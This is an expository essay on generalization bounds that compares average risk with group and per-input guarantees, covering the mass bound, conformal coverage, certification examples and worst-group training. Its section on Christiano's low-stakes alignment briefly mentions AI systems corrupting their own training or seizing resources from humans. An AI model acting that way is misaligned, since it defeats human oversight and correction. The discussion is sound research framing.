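# Average-case risk bounds versus per-input and subgroup guarantees

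## Average error, group error and error on a single input

In statistical learning theory, a generalization bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new cases. The classical bounds apply to the model's average error over all the cases it will meet. An average error of 1 percent doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. The errors may be scattered more or less at random across the population, or they may all fall on patients with one rare disease. Researchers in machine learning and statistics disagree about whether a guarantee should cover the average, each group on some list, or every single input. Most of that disagreement depends on a few definitions and one short inequality.

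### A bound from held-out cases

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the usual model in a very bare form. There is an unknown probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$. Here $x$ is an input (a scan, a loan application, this morning's barometer reading) and $y$ is its label, the correct answer. The part of $D$ that governs $x$ alone is the input distribution. A model $f$ maps each input to a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a penalty between 0 and 1, given the label. Zero-one loss is the simplest choice: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. The average risk of a fixed model is its expected loss over the whole distribution,

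$$R = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which under zero-one loss is just the overall error rate.

Nobody can compute $R$, because nobody knows $D$. What a developer can do is keep back $n$ labelled cases during training, run the finished model on them and count the errors, $k$. If the cases come independently from $D$, each one is a coin flip that lands on "error" with probability $R$, so $k$ follows a binomial distribution. Suppose now that $R$ were equal to some value $p$. The probability of $k$ errors or fewer would be

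$$\mathrm{Bin}(n, k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Pick a small $\delta$, say 0.05, discard every $p$ for which this probability falls below $\delta$, and write $U(n,k,\delta)$ for the largest $p$ that survives. Langford's test set bound is then

$$\Pr\big(R \le U(n,k,\delta)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

for every distribution and every model. A looser version, which usually goes by Hoeffding's name, needs no computer:

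$$R \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square-root form can be much looser than the exact binomial form. With 100 errors in 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root form gives a bound of 2.2 percent and the exact form gives about 1.2 percent. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes the exact form as the most precise for losses that take only the values 0 and 1, and recommends always using it for them. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives the exact bound for a model that makes no errors, $U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$. By that formula, 299 error-free cases are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that $R$ is at most 1 percent.

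The confidence level is a probability over draws of the held-out sample, not a probability about the next patient. At most a fraction $\delta$ of the samples that $D$ might have supplied would yield a bound below the true $R$. To derive the 5 percent, suppose a model is always wrong on a set of inputs that has probability 1 percent under $D$ and always right elsewhere. It makes no errors on 299 cases exactly when the sample misses that set, which happens with probability $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5 percent.

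The result requires that the developer settle on the model without knowledge of the held-out cases and that those cases be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Langford calls independence the only assumption in the mathematical model that nobody can verify.

His running example is a weather classifier that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90 percent confidence, the square-root formula puts its true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation narrows this to between 0.30 and 0.47. Both intervals are correct. Since the classifier never predicts rain, all 38 errors fall on rainy days, but a person who has only the interval cannot know this.

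Other bounds use the training cases instead of held-out data and add a term for the freedom the learner had in choosing a model. In their standard forms, they still limit an expected loss over all of $D$. PAC-Bayesian bounds also average over a distribution of models. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, point out that such bounds often fail to capture imbalances between subgroups. Independent sampling tends to reproduce the population's imbalances, so a learner can have a high error rate on an underrepresented group even when its average error is low.

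### Risk within a group

A group $g$ is a set of inputs: patients over 70, applications from one postcode, photographs taken at night. Its group mass $p_g$ is the probability that a random input belongs to it. The group risk is the model's expected loss on the inputs that do,

$$R_g = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid X \in g] = \frac{1}{p_g}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}\,\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}$ equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. These are the definitions of Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, in slightly different notation. Their motivating case is a classifier for lung cancer. If the aggressive forms are rarer than the others, a learning algorithm may reach its best overall accuracy with a classifier whose errors fall mostly on the aggressive forms, which is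 about the worst place for them.

Suppose that a collection of groups splits the inputs without overlap, so that each input belongs to exactly one. Then the indicators $\mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}$ add up to 1 for every input, and one can insert their sum into the definition of $R$ without changing its value:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_g \mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\Big] = \sum_g p_g R_g.$$

The average risk is the sum of the group risks, each weighted by the group's probability mass. A rare group has a small weight, so its errors barely affect the average.

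How bad can things be inside one group, if all that anyone knows is $R$? Take the split into $g$ and everything else. Then $R = p_g R_g + (1 - p_g) R_{\text{rest}}$, and since a loss is never negative, dropping the second term can only lower the right-hand side. So $R \ge p_g R_g$, or

$$R_g \le \frac{R}{p_g}.$$

The mass bound says that a group's risk is at most the average risk $R$ divided by the group's share of the population. If $R$ is at most 1 percent, a group that makes up half of the population has a risk of at most 2 percent, and a group that makes up 10 percent has a risk of at most 10 percent. For a group that makes up 1 percent, the bound reaches 100 percent, so the model may be wrong about every member. For smaller groups, the bound exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out. The average alone gives no tighter bound that holds for arbitrary groups.

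The mass bound is weak, but it follows from the bound on $R$ by arithmetic and requires knowing only a group's mass. Whenever the held-out sample gives a correct limit on $R$, the limits on all groups therefore hold at once, including groups that overlap and groups that nobody thought of until afterwards. In the example with 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the exact bound on $R$ was about 1.2 percent, so every group of mass 10 percent has a risk of at most about 12 percent, at the same 95 percent confidence.

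### Two models with the same average

Consider two models for the same task, and a rare group with mass 1 percent. Model A errs on 0.995 percent of cases in every group. Model B errs on 50 percent of the rare group and on 0.5 percent of everyone else. B's average risk is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00995,$$

the same 0.995 percent as A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the rare group (mass 1%) | 0.995% | 50% |
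| Risk in the rest (mass 99%) | 0.995% | 0.5% |
| Average risk | 0.995% | 0.995% |
| Expected errors in 10,000 held-out cases | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Expected errors among the 100 or so from the rare group | about 1 | about 50 |

Even a tight bound on average error cannot distinguish these models. Under either model, a random held-out case is an error with probability 0.00995, so the number of errors in the sample has the same distribution for both. A developer could collect ten million cases and learn $R$ to several decimal places, but still couldn't tell from the error count which model is which. Yet B is the better model for 99 percent of the population, with about half of A's error rate.

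The developer can tell A and B apart by using a record of which cases belong to the rare group and applying the test set bound to those hundred or so cases alone. With one error in 100, A's risk on the group is at most about 4.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With fifty errors in 100, B's risk on the group is clearly high. This test requires someone to have thought of the group and marked its members.

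In the description of model A, "every group" cannot mean every possible set of inputs, at least when the input determines the label. The inputs on which A errs form a set of mass 0.995 percent, and A is wrong on all of them. So A's error rate can be even only across some list of groups, and anyone who claims this evenness for a real model should be able to provide the list.

### What "risk on one input" can mean

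Push the idea of a group to its limit, and the group contains a single input. The conditional risk at $x$ is the model's expected loss given that input,

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid X = x],$$

and the average risk is its mean over the input distribution, $R = \mathbb{E}\,[R(X)]$. The formula is simple enough. What it amounts to depends on how labels arise.

In some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the input determines the label. With a fixed model and zero-one loss, $R(x)$ is then 0 if the model is right about $x$ and 1 if it is wrong. In such a task, "a 1 percent risk of error on this input" can only describe someone's uncertainty about whether the model is right, or the error rate over a larger set of inputs from which this one came.

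In other tasks the label is noisy. Of two mornings with identical barometer readings, one can turn wet and the other stay dry, and Langford's model allows for this by making $D$ a distribution over input-label pairs. $R(x)$ can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it rains on 30 percent of the days with reading $x$, a forecast of "no rain" has $R(x) = 0.3$ and a forecast of "rain" has $R(x) = 0.7$, so no classifier that uses only the barometer can have an error below 0.3 at $x$.

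This noise depends partly on what $x$ leaves out. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, quotes the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She added that the risk differs from woman to woman. On that figure, a model that predicted cancer for every carrier would have a conditional risk of 13 percent at the input "carrier". Adding family history to the record would split that input into many, each with its own figure. Dawid finds that individual risks are essentially unique if one starts from them and works out what they imply for group frequencies, but only relative to a specified body of information, and they typically can't be computed. He concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level", but is still useful in practice to people who know the pitfalls.

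*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) gives a similar caution about risk assessment in court. It treats a group's risk as the arithmetic mean of its members' individual risks, which need not be observable. A person either reoffends or does not, and that one outcome is not enough to determine the probability behind it. Similarly, model B's 50 percent error rate in the rare group may mean that every member has an even chance of a wrong prediction, or that the model is always wrong about half of them and always right about the other half. The group error rate cannot distinguish between these cases, just as the average error could not distinguish between models A and B.

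A third usage places the randomness in training. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) defines the accuracy at a single labelled point as the probability that a randomized training procedure produces a classifier that gets this point right. The paper then tracks that probability as training continues and overall accuracy rises. On many points the two rise together, but on some the pointwise accuracy falls. From such points, Kaplun and colleagues assembled 1,000 labelled images on which standard models did worse as they improved on CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark. A 20 percent improvement on CIFAR-10 went with a drop of nearly 20 percent on these images. A developer who lowers the average risk may therefore raise the risk at particular inputs. However, pointwise accuracy in this sense describes a training procedure, whereas $R(x)$ describes one fixed model.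 A hospital that has installed a classifier needs to know whether that classifier is right about a given scan, and the share of classifiers from the same training procedure that would be right is at best indirect evidence.

### Prediction sets and their coverage

Some methods respond to uncertainty by returning a set of candidate answers. The best known is conformal prediction, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes its simplest variety, split conformal prediction. The method fits any model $f$ on one part of the data. On each of the remaining $n$ cases, the calibration set, it computes a score that is high when the true label fits the model badly, such as the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes $q$ to be the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is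 the tolerated error rate. With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 900th score. For a new input $x$, the method returns the set $C(x)$ of all labels whose score is at most $q$, which for the absolute error is the interval $f(x) \pm q$. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives a short proof based on ranks. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable (as with independent draws from one distribution), then the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The method is distribution-free because its guarantee holds for every distribution $D$, however poor the model, although a poor model produces wide sets. This guarantee is called marginal coverage, $\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$,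 where the probability is over the inputs as well as the labels and the data. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires $\Pr(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$ at every input $x$, except possibly on a set of probability zero. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as impossible to achieve in general without additional assumptions.

These two kinds of coverage differ in the same way as $R$ and $R(x)$, with "the set misses the true answer" as the loss. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will fall after treatment. Ranges with 95 percent marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate. By the mass bound,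 those young patients could then make up at most 5 percent of arrivals. The paper also proves the mass bound in terms of coverage. Guaranteeing 95 percent coverage in every group of mass 10 percent or more through marginal coverage alone requires marginal coverage of 99.5 percent, and the resulting intervals may be too wide to help the doctor much.

### Three positions on what to guarantee

Defenders of the average bound argue that $R$ is the right quantity to certify because it measures how many mistakes a model will make in total, and because a modest held-out sample can establish it for any distribution. Defenders of group guarantees want a separate limit on $R_g$ for every declared group, meaning one named before anyone examined the certifying data, so that a model like B cannot pass just by having low error on everyone else. Defenders of per-input guarantees want a statement that holds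 for the specified input without averaging over others, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis gets no benefit from other patients' correct ones.

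## The case for bounding the average

An average bound requires very little. The test set bound does not depend on the model's size or training method. A network with a billion parameters gets the same bound as Langford's barometer rule if both make the same number of errors on test sets of equal size.

### Bounds for large networks

Bounds computed from the training data have a worse record. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it only limits the error rate to 100 percent or more, because no error rate can exceed 100 percent anyway. In the slides *Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) quote Jiang and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time.

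The difficulty is that training selects a model after the fact, so a low training error may be partly luck. The bound has to allow for every other model that training might have produced. One way to limit this allowance is to count the bits needed to describe the model. Suppose someone fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, with no description forming the beginning of another. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model whose description takes $b$ bits satisfies

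$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on the $n$ training cases. Above about 2.9 bits per training case, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, has 1,281,167 training images, which allows about 3.7 million bits. ResNet50, a mid-sized image classifier, has 25.6 million parameters and takes up some 820 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. To get anything out of this formula, one would have to compress it more than 200-fold.

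Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic networks on ImageNet. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, did the same for pretrained language models. Both guarantees cover the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original.

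Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a bound for the original networks. They divide the space of images into 200 regions by assigning each image to the nearest of 200 centres, then count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a penalty computed from these counts. They evaluated it at 95 percent confidence for 30 networks pretrained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million parameters. With randomly placed centres, the bounds range from 40 to 56 percent. Placing the centres by clustering ImageNet's validation images lowers each bound by about 10 percentage points. This gives a bound of 30.0 percent for one large vision transformer, which has a training error of 3.5 percent and a test error of 20.3 percent. The bound applies to the average error on new images from the same distribution.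 The regions are used only to compute the penalty, and the method does not bound the error in each region separately.

There is reason to doubt the theorem, though. For a given set of centres, the penalty is the same for every network, 26.5 points in the best case, and the theorem allows the network to depend on its training data in any way. A network that memorised every training photograph and guessed on all others would have zero training error, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5 percent, but it would be wrong on nearly every new photograph. The proof seems to go wrong by holding the trained network fixed and then treating the training images as fresh draws. Until someone repairs that step, the 30.0 percent figure is a claim by Than and Phan, not an established guarantee.

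The case for bounding the average doesn't depend on it. ImageNet also has 50,000 validation images, enough that the square-root bound adds only 0.55 percentage points to the observed error and gives the same transformer a limit of 20.9 percent. A developer who wants the bound to hold for all 30 networks at once can divide $\delta$ by 30, which raises the addition to 0.8 points. Both bounds assume that nobody chose the networks by their scores on those images, which is doubtful for such a heavily used benchmark. A fresh sample of the same size would avoid this problem.

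### The total cost of 100,000 decisions

Suppose that a screening programme makes 100,000 decisions a year and that each wrong one costs £200, say for a repeat appointment. Expectations add up whether or not the errors are independent, so the expected yearly cost is

$$£200 \times \sum_{i=1}^{100{,}000} \Pr(\text{error in case } i) = £200 \times 100{,}000 \times R.$$

The right-hand side has no term for groups. Models A and B from the previous section both have $R = 0.995$ percent, so they cost the same. A third model, C, errs on 60 percent of the rare group and 0.2 percent of everyone else.

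| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors among 1,000 people in the rare group | 10 | 500 | 600 |
| Expected errors among the other 99,000 | 985 | 495 | 198 |
| Total | 995 | 995 | 798 |
| Cost at £200 per error | £199,000 | £199,000 | £159,600 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the programme should use C. Requiring A instead because of C's record in the rare group would cause 197 more errors a year, and those errors would also affect people.

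The equal price is a strong assumption. If an error in the rare group is a missed cancer that costs £10,000, A costs about £297,000 a year and B about £5.1 million. A defender of the average can put these prices into the loss function, so that $R$ becomes the average cost of a decision. The bound still holds but loosens, because the square-root margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With 10,000 held-out cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin is £122 per decision, while the true averages are about £3 for A and £51 for B. Bounds that take the variance into account can be tighter. Someone must also work out which patients' errors are expensive, which comes close to drawing up a list of groups.

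### An attempt to certify each intent

Finer guarantees need more data, and developers often don't have it. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, studied software assistants that answer repeated requests from a store of earlier responses, a cache, to avoid calling a large language model every time. A small classifier guesses the intent behind each request, such as checking the calendar or turning off the lights. If its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, the assistant uses the stored response for that intent. Otherwise it passes the request to the language model. The dangerous event is a confident wrong guess, because the assistant then silently does the wrong thing. Its probability is

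$$R(\tau) = \Pr\big(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(X) \ge \tau\big),$$

an average over all requests. Basu looked for the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on $R(\tau)$ stays within 10 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

One of Basu's datasets was MASSIVE, a public collection of requests to voice assistants, which supplied 549 calibration cases across eight intents. That was plenty when the cases were pooled. The square-root correction was 4.6 points, and the certified threshold let the assistant answer 94 percent of test requests from the cache, with a measured risk of 6.3 percent.

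Basu then ran the procedure separately on each of the eight intents, and only calendar checking qualified. It had 167 calibration cases, and its certified threshold let the cache handle 60.7 percent of calendar requests. The other seven intents had between 32 and 78 cases each. No intent qualified on NyayaBench v2, a harder collection with 20 intents and 134 calibration cases, where the largest intent had 16 cases.

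Basu puts the minimum at about 120 cases per intent. That number comes from the square-root correction, which with $\delta = 0.1$ doesn't fall below 10 points until $n$ reaches 116, even if the classifier makes no confident errors. The exact bound requires far fewer cases, dropping below 10 percent at 22 cases with no errors and at 38 with one. So the seven MASSIVE intents that failed might have qualified at thresholds strict enough to exclude every error, although the cache might then have answered few requests. NyayaBench v2 does have too few cases, since 16 cases with no errors still leave a limit of 13 percent.

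For assistants with 10 to 20 intents, Basu recommends one aggregate certificate and monitoring each intent's error rate without a formal guarantee. The alternatives are to collect much more data or pool it across similar intents.

The mass bound shows how much an aggregate certificate implies for a single intent. Calendar requests make up about 30 percent of the MASSIVE calibration cases, so an overall risk of at most 10 percent limits the risk for those requests to 33 percent. An intent with 32 of the 549 cases has a mass of about 6 percent, so the certificate allows a confident error on every request with that intent. Such errors are merely annoying for weather queries, but for payments or health care, which Basu gives as examples of high stakes, the monitoring would have to provide the protection.

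### When no single decision matters much

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021), a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), describes conditions under which average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from humans, since retraining would come too late to correct them.

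His formal version considers a sequence of $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that the choice of one output can make to $U_t$, and let $k$ be the delay, in steps, before new data can influence the system's decisions. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y_t^*$ for the output of an aligned model. Then

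$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

The left-hand side is the total loss from running the actual system instead of an aligned one. The equation holds because $U_t(y_t)$ is defined to include aligned behaviour from step $t+1$ onwards, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$ and neighbouring terms cancel. The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses from single decisions, each at most $\rho$, so a system with a low average loss also has a low total loss.

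Christiano's target is a total loss of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, or $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. With a delay of $k = 100$ steps, and leaving constants aside, the loss per decision is $0.1\rho$ after a million decisions and $0.01\rho$ after a hundred million. The target is only worth having if $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small relative to everything at stake.

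Unlike the test set bound, this argument doesn't need a fixed distribution. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but it keeps learning from the new inputs, and by assumption its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The learning guarantee is less secure, because the theorems behind the $\sqrt{T}$ rate apply to convex losses, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar rate in practice but admits that the argument for it is heuristic.

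He also doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He treats the low-stakes case as one part of the alignment problem and handling catastrophes as the other. Irreversible errors are the main reason for wanting a guarantee on each input. He thinks even a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that humans don't understand. A low average loss doesn't protect against that if the loss doesn't measure what people care about.

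### Who bears the errors

The screening programme pays for 995 errors under both A and B, so it has no financial reason to prefer either. But a patient in the rare group has a strong reason to prefer A, because her chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 100 under A and 1 in 2 under B.

One reply is that someone who doesn't yet know which group they will belong to faces an overall risk of exactly $R$, and so would choose C over A. This argument is reasonable for a citizen voting on a screening programme years in advance, but much less persuasive to a patient who knows she has the rare condition.

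In some applications, the same person also uses the model repeatedly. Basu's users repeat their requests dozens of times a week, so the same people get both right and wrong answers, and the average describes what a user experiences. But this holds only for users whose requests resemble the general mix. Someone who mostly makes the kind of request that the classifier gets wrong will get much worse results than the average.

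The programme could also compensate those who lose. Choosing C over A saves £39,400 a year, or about £67 for each of the 590 additional errors in the rare group. That may be fair compensation for a wasted afternoon, but it is far too little for a missed cancer.

### When the mix of groups changes

Let $p$ be the share of cases that come from model B's weak group. Its average risk is

$$R = 0.5\,p + 0.005\,(1-p) = 0.005 + 0.495\,p.$$

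At $p = 0.01$ this is 0.995 percent, as before. If the weak group grows to 20 percent of cases, say because the clinic opens a branch in another district, the average rises to 10.4 percent, and the programme's expected errors rise from 995 to 10,400. Model B's risk within each group hasn't changed. Model A, with equal risk in both groups, stays at 0.995 percent. The original certificate was correct for the old population but no longer applies, because the new cases come from a different distribution. The slope of 0.495 is the difference between B's two group risks, which can't be calculated from the old average alone.

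A developer can add a safety margin. Basu tests one that keeps the certificate valid for any shift that raises the error rate by at most a chosen amount. Basu suggests one point for seasonal changes and five points for a new intent. On MASSIVE, the one-point margin reduced the share of requests that the cache could answer from 73.8 to 62.7 percent. Neither margin would have covered B, whose error rate rises by 9.4 points.

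Measuring again is more promising, because checking an average takes few labelled cases. Among 300 recent cases with known labels, B would make about 3 errors under the old mix and about 31 under the new one, a difference that is easy to see. But the labels may arrive slowly. A screening programme can wait years to learn which results were wrong, and until then it would make about 9,400 more errors per 100,000 decisions at the new rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on Christiano's conditions, that a single error does little harm and that correction is quick.

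A developer who has estimated the risk $R_g$ for each group can calculate the average risk under a new mix of groups without waiting for new labels. The new average is $\sum_g p'_g R_g$, where $p'_g$ is the new share of group $g$, found by counting the new cases in each group. This calculation is correct as long as the risk within each group stays the same. Separate group estimates are therefore useful even to someone who cares only about the average.

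## The case for bounding the error of every declared group

Suppose a list of groups splits a population without overlap, and a model errs on at most 1 percent of cases in each group. Its average risk is then also at most 1 percent. As long as the risk within each group stays the same, a change in the mix of groups like the one that raised model B's error rate tenfold can't push the average above that limit. A patient in a small group also gets a limit on the error rate in her own group, which a limit on the average doesn't provide. These are the main reasons to limit $R_g$ separately for every declared group. The main obstacle is the number of labelled cases each limit requires.

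### One bound for each group

For a finished model, the developer can apply the test set bound to $n_g$ held-out cases from group $g$ to get an upper limit on $R_g$. Any of the $K$ groups' limits could be wrong, so the developer allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/K$. The probability that at least one fails is then at most $K \times \delta/K = \delta$, whether or not the groups overlap.

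If the target is a risk of at most 1 percent and the model makes no errors on the group's cases, the developer needs $0.99^{n_g} \le \delta/K$, or

$$n_g \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\ln(1/0.99)}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, that gives 299 cases for one group, as in the earlier example, and 597 cases per group for 20 groups. The number of cases needed per group grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so a long list requires few more cases per group than a short one.

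| Declared groups | Error-free cases needed in each | Random draws that yield this many, on average, from a group of mass 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 20 | 597 | 597,000 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

Small groups require many random draws, as the last column shows. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of the population appears about once in a thousand draws, so collecting 597 cases takes about 597,000 draws, or about 640,000 for a 95 percent chance of getting that many. If hospital records show who belongs to the group, the developer can sample from it directly and label only 597 cases. Those cases must still be representative of the group. If they all come from one specialist clinic, the limit holds only for that clinic's patients.

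A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. A model with a true risk of 0.1 percent in each group has only a 55 percent chance of making no errors in 597 cases from one group, and less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in all 20. With 2,000 cases per group, the developer can allow eight errors in each and still conclude that the risk is at most 1 percent. The same model would have a more than 99 percent chance of passing in all 20 groups. A sensible plan for 20 groups therefore needs about 40,000 labelled cases in total, if the groups don't overlap and the developer can sample from each one directly.

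### When a group has too few cases

A developer who can't find enough cases for a group can decide in advance to certify only where the bound meets the target. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, built such a rule for systems that turn a medical image into a recommended action. They count an error when a severe condition gets a harmful recommendation, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. With probability at least 95 percent, every certificate their procedure issues is correct.

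Li and Yu tried the procedure on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. They had 344 severe cases for testing error rates: 302 melanomas and 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, a rarer skin cancer. At an error limit of 5 percent, the procedure certified the severe cases as a whole and the melanomas separately. It did not certify the carcinomas, although the system had made no errors on the 42 cases, because the upper bound on their error rate was 21.6 percent.

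That bound is partly due to the number of tests. Li and Yu compared many candidate policies, so they divided a total failure probability of 5 percent among about 1,350 tests, allowing each only 0.0037 percent. But the carcinomas would have failed even a single test at 95 percent confidence, because 42 error-free cases give an upper limit of 6.9 percent on the error rate, and a 5 percent limit requires 59. The number of tests mattered more for their chest X-rays. To certify a 1 percent limit there, they would have needed 1,233 error-free severe cases with the full set of policies or 459 with a single policy, but they had only 366.

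A refusal means only that the data are too few or the errors too many to support the claim, so the carcinoma patients may still be safe. Li and Yu's procedure keeps the system running after a refusal, and these patients get recommendations from the same policy as everyone else, without a certificate for their group. A hospital could adopt a stricter rule and have the model abstain on every group that lacks a certificate, passing those cases to a doctor. That works for patients over 70, whose age is on record, but not for patients with carcinomas, because nobody knows who they are until after the diagnosis. The calculation also has to penalize abstention. When Li and Yu added a referral option with a low enough penalty, the selected policy referred every patient.

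### Prediction sets with coverage in every group

Conformal prediction also has a group version. When groups don't overlap, the developer runs split conformal prediction separately in each, so each group gets its own threshold. With a tolerated error rate of 10 percent, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets no finite threshold, so the method returns every possible label for its members. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces this approach to 2003 work by Vovk and colleagues, who named it Mondrian after the painter's rectangles.

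Young patients, whom Barber, Candès and colleagues used to show how marginal coverage can fail, would then have 90 percent coverage. However, that figure is an average over possible calibration sets. By the variance formula in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points when a group has 100 cases. A hospital that calibrates once could easily end up with 86 percent coverage for one of its groups. A certificate from the test set bound gives a stronger kind of guarantee, because its 95 percent confidence applies to the limit the developer computed.

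Most people belong to several groups. Suppose the thresholds are 8 for patients over 70, 12 for smokers and 15 for diabetics. One solution is to use the highest threshold that applies, so a 75-year-old diabetic smoker gets 15. Every group keeps its coverage, because no member gets a threshold lower than the group's own. But many members get sets that are wider than necessary. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes Barber and colleagues' earlier method for overlapping groups as slow to compute and overly conservative.

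Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), avoid this by fitting all the thresholds together. In the case of groups, the threshold for input $x$ is a sum of contributions from the groups that contain it,

$$q(x) = \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbf{1}\{x \in g\}.$$

Quantile regression, a standard statistical method, fits the numbers $\beta_g$ by minimising an asymmetric loss. A score above the threshold adds $1-\alpha$ to the loss per unit of distance, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, and a score below it adds $\alpha$ per unit.

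It gives coverage in every group because, when the loss is at its minimum, raising any one $\beta_g$ slightly can't lower it. Such a change lowers the loss at rate $1-\alpha$ for each member of $g$ with a score above the threshold and raises it at rate $\alpha$ for each other member. So $\alpha$ times the number of members at or below the threshold must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the number above it. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of the group therefore lies at or below the threshold. The same argument applies to every group on the list at once, whether or not they overlap.

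The new case has no label, so the method tries each candidate label. It adds the new case to the data with that label, refits the thresholds and keeps the label if its score doesn't exceed the threshold. When the candidate is the true label, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so its score is as likely to exceed the threshold as that of any other member of its groups. Coverage in each group is therefore at least $1-\alpha$.

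This method may produce large prediction sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) compares it with a less demanding method and finds that it produces sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger. The method computes a new threshold for each input, but it still guarantees only average coverage over a group, so coverage could be 100 percent for half of the smokers and 80 percent for the other half.

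### Training for the worst group

A certificate reports a group's risk without lowering it. Standard training minimises the average loss on the training cases, so it has little reason to fix errors in a rare group. Group distributionally robust optimization, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, instead looks for the model with the lowest loss in its worst group:

$$\min_f \max_g \hat{R}_g(f),$$

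where $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss on the training cases from group $g$. Of the three models in the screening example, this rule picks A, whose worst group has an error rate of 0.995 percent, over B with 50 percent and C with 60 percent.

One standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images labeled by type of bird, with the background as a separate attribute. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by using the background to predict the label. It then fails on the rare combinations, such as a waterbird over land.

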